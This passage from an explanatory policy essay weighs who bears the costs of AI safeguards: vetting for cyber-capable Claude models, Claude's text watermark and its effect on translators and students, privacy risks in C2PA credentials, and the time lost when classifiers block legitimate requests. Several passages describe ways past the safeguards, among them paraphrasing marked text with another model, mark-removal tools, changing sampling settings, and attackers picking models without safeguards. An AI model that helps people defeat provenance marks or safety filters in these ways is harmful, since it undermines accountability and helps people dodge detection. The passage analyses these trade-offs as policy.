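To reach the lowest level, an individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. That is a small burden for most people, but a larger one for a researcher who works under a pseudonym.

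The middle level of access is much harder for small firms to get. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Freelancers can't apply for this level, however skilled they are. Firms need separate approval to use their access on behalf of clients.

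Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic stores enrolled users' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A journalist who investigates malware through an enrolled account leaves Anthropic a record of every question. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its discretion.

These demands are meant to stop criminals from stealing an account that will write exploits or getting one by lying, but they favour large organisations, which already have auditors, certificates and staff to fill in forms. In late May, AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, described the first group of approved applicants as tiny. Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the model would power Anthropic's code-scanning product and that a $35 million fund would help secure open-source software.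 Open-source maintainers can therefore benefit without passing the higher levels of vetting, as long as the money and tools reach them.

Foreign organisations face an additional obstacle, because the US government helps to review every application for the highest level of access. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners. A European power company may need the model as much as an American one, but its access depends partly on a foreign government.

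After the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5, more than 100 security specialists signed an open letter saying that the order to withdraw it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. One signatory, the security executive Alex Stamos, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that exploit demonstrations also help security teams understand what to protect.

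Zack Korman, a security startup co-founder and critic of the letter, noted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that most defenders had no access to the stronger Mythos model anyway. The government's order took Fable 5 away from them, but Anthropic's vetting had already kept them from Mythos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that some experts also feared a lasting effect, in which companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders already rely on.

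### The reaction to Claude's watermark

When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, it did not at first explain how the mark worked. John Gruber, a technology writer, guessed at invisible characters. In *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (Daring Fireball, 2026), he asked what would happen to someone who quoted marked text in an article they had written themselves, and thought the plan should be "poison to the Claude brand". Slashdot quotes a Forbes report of a "firestorm on X", in which users feared that AI-assisted writing would carry a permanent "scarlet letter".

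The pattern is in the choice of words, so the guess about invisible characters was wrong. Gruber's question still matters because several quoted paragraphs could make an otherwise human article look partly AI-written, although a single quoted sentence is far too short for the detector. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), Gruber also criticises the real method for hiding a signal in the words themselves. This objection is partly a matter of principle, so Google's finding that readers rated marked and unmarked answers alike doesn't fully answer it.

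A more practical complaint concerns proofreading. The EU's marking rules mostly exempt it, but Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objects that Anthropic marks the output anyway. Stan contrasts this with the lenient rules for publishers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a publisher generally has to disclose AI text only if it informs the public on certain matters of public interest, and not if someone reviews the text and takes legal responsibility for it. A newspaper with an editor can therefore publish an AI-written article without a visible label. The article would still carry the invisible mark, because the provider's duty to mark is separate from the publisher's duty to disclose.

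Anthropic replies that light corrections may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Stan's title is therefore accurate about the policy but misleading about the usual result. The reply is weaker for heavier editing. In the simplified one-layer example from the section on watermarks, if Claude freely reworded 400 words of a 1,000-word essay, the text would average 560 ones instead of the 500 expected by chance. That difference is 3.8 standard deviations, enough for most detectors to flag the essay.

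Translation is the hardest case because the translated text carries the full mark. Suppose a Brazilian scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, while an American colleague does the same research and asks Claude only to check the spelling. Both did all of the thinking, but only the Brazilian's paper carries a strong mark. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* likewise argues that a paper by a researcher who isn't a native English speaker deserves more credit than an unedited chatbot essay. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) adds that some disabled people also have good reasons to use these tools.

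People outside Europe bear the cost of a European law. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, finds this hard to believe, since websites often block visitors by country. But the place a request comes from doesn't show who will read the text, since an American company might use Claude to write to customers in France.

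Until recently, people could avoid the mark by choosing an older Claude model, but Anthropic has since extended it to those models. Six of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choice is. This workaround is more useful to programmers than to most people using the chatbot.

Lilian Edwards, a law professor, mostly takes Anthropic's side. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, Edwards (2026) argues that the law neither requires nor forbids a mark on lightly edited text, and that a mark limited to fully AI-written text would have little use. Edwards advises anyone whose reputation a Claude mark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of the work. That is sound advice for a novelist who has other ways to edit a manuscript, but it is much harder on someone who needs Claude for translation.

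### Accusations based on a genuine mark

People usually worry that a detector will flag text no AI has touched. A correct detection can do more damage if the person reading the result misunderstands it. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays. Claude wrote 200 of them, and translated another 300 that students had written in their first language. If the detector finds every mark and wrongly flags one unmarked essay in 1,000, the results are:

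| Essays | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude | 200 | 200 |
| Translated by Claude | 300 | 300 |
| No use of Claude | 9,500 | About 10 |

In this invented example, only 200 of about 510 flagged essays (39%) were Claude's own work. Better detection would help the ten students whom the detector flagged by mistake, but not the 300 whose essays it flagged correctly. Whether those 300 broke a rule depends on what the university allows. Any institution with many second-language writers could face the same problem.

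A student who has another company's model paraphrase Claude's essay will often escape detection. Tsai (2026), a software developer's blog, includes the argument that honest users get the problems while dishonest ones use tools that leave no mark. Edwards describes a tool for removing the mark by the developer Guillaume Meyer, who objects to how Claude's watermark works. Edwards expects that most people won't bother with such tools.

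Educational organisations can use Anthropic's text detector but private individuals can't, so a university could run a test that an accused student can't repeat. A provider could keep its key secret and still test a disputed text at the accused person's request.

Accusations can also come from outside universities. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a human draft could put an AI mark on it. Masnick thinks people hostile to any use of AI will use the mark against everyone, because it shows whether AI was used but not how much. No source yet counts the people wrongly accused because of Claude's mark, so the size of the problem is unknown.

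Edwards also worries that platforms' automated systems might start treating a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that a post is deceptive or unlawful. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform had yet started filtering content by watermark. Some platforms already disadvantage AI content in other ways. Axios reports that Snap stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, so creators who openly use AI there may lose some of their audience.

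### How a file can expose a source

Claude's text mark doesn't identify the user, so it can't reveal who someone is by itself. If an employee uses Claude to summarise a company's secret files and leaks the summary, the mark shows only that Claude was involved. A content credential can hold much more information, and it can expose people who have never used AI.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a July 2026 report from a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, explores this danger through seven invented scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to the credential of every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later she films a confrontation between managers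 and workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but its credential contains her name.

Removing names doesn't always hide who published a file. For example, a human rights organisation might publish footage from a war zone anonymously but sign its work in safer countries. If both sets of files show which tool made them, and few people in the war zone use that tool, a hostile government can match the footage to the organisation's public archive.

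Checking a credential can also reduce a viewer's privacy. Some checking tools contact an outside server, which can record the viewer's internet address, approximate location and the time. The C2PA standard doesn't require the tool to tell the viewer or ask for consent. Techdirt finds this odd in a region that has spent years making websites ask permission before they track visitors.

WITNESS groups the dangers into government misuse, capture of the system's architecture, and mistakes in how companies build their products. A government could require journalists to register their identity before signing their work, without changing the technical standard. In *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, Phillips (2026) describes another scenario, in which someone loses a job opportunity for having verified content that the government disliked. About 30 experts reviewed the study,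 which shows how such harms could happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* replies that the standard requires no sensitive information, and that since version 2.0 its core statements can't include explicit personal details. This helps, but it wouldn't protect the filmmaker, because her software adds her name through a separate extension. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* acknowledges the risk to viewers, rating the loss of privacy through tracking "high" on four of its five scales.

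WITNESS supports content credentials but wants limits on how governments and companies use them set now, before people are harmed. In its comments on the EU's marking code, WITNESS (2026) asked that records include user data only where strictly necessary, that data protection law cover it, and that nobody collect it all in one place. A company could prevent the filmmaker's exposure much more simply by leaving her name out unless she chooses to add it.

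Technical designs can go further. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who wants to show that a picture comes from a news agency without revealing who took it. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a court or government could then force it to give up the name. Paquin describes options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Even the strongest would give limited protection to the organisation in the war zone, since using a rare tool still narrows the search for the signer.

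The filmmaker could also delete the credential, but AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* predicts that as signed recordings become normal, material with missing or suspicious provenance will attract more scrutiny. A source who removes her name for safety would then make her evidence look less credible.

### Platforms and providers

Marking moves work from the companies that make AI content to the companies that distribute it. Platforms have to read several kinds of mark, display labels and deal with complaints. Edwards notes that from 2027 California will also bar large platforms from stripping marks where they can technically avoid it. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), European broadcasters warned that a broad definition of "deepfake" in the EU's draft guidelines would lead to systematic over-labelling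 of trusted media. Broadcasters have an interest in fewer duties, but viewers would learn little from a label on nearly everything.

Watermarking places little burden on providers, since Google's text watermark adds well under 1% to the time a model takes to generate text. Restrictions require far more work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also risked losing customers whose harmless requests it blocked. A small company couldn't easily move so many people to one problem, so strict safety duties may strengthen the largest providers despite the expense.

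### Who pays when a measure fails?

When people evade a ban, their victims are still harmed, and everyone who obeys the ban still bears its burden. If a man uses an overseas website to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph, the filters at OpenAI and Google don't protect her. Platforms can add to the harm by responding badly. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the group told Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, that Meta had failed to deal with sexualised AI impersonation. Campbell and colleagues point out that cyberattackers can choose a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use whatever their employer has approved.

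Defenders of restrictions can reply that prevented crimes are harder to count than refusals. A provider hears from programmers whose requests it blocks, but not from a hospital whose records its restrictions protected from an attacker. Because the hospital isn't a customer, its losses from an attack would not appear in the provider's accounts, so without outside pressure the provider has a reason to block too little.

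In the invented coding service from the section on classifiers, the ordinary setting blocked about 111 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes five minutes, the filter saves more time than it wastes only if stopping a dangerous request saves the victims more than about nine hours of work on average. The stricter setting stopped nine more dangerous requests and blocked 20,000 more legitimate ones, so stopping each extra dangerous request would have to save about 185 hours. A serious attack on a hospital would take up far more of its victims' time than that, but many dangerous requests would never lead to a successful attack, and some of the people blocked would use another tool.

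When a mark fails, it can harm someone who did nothing wrong, such as a student facing a disciplinary hearing or a source whose name stayed in a file. Supporters of provenance can reply that better design would prevent much of this. Software can leave names out by default, checking tools can work without contacting a server, and detectors can report uncertain results as uncertain, all without stopping the mark from working.

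A text watermark can't distinguish a translation from an essay that Claude invented, however well it is designed. Whether the mark harms the translator depends on the teacher or editor who reads the result and on whether they ask to see the original draft.
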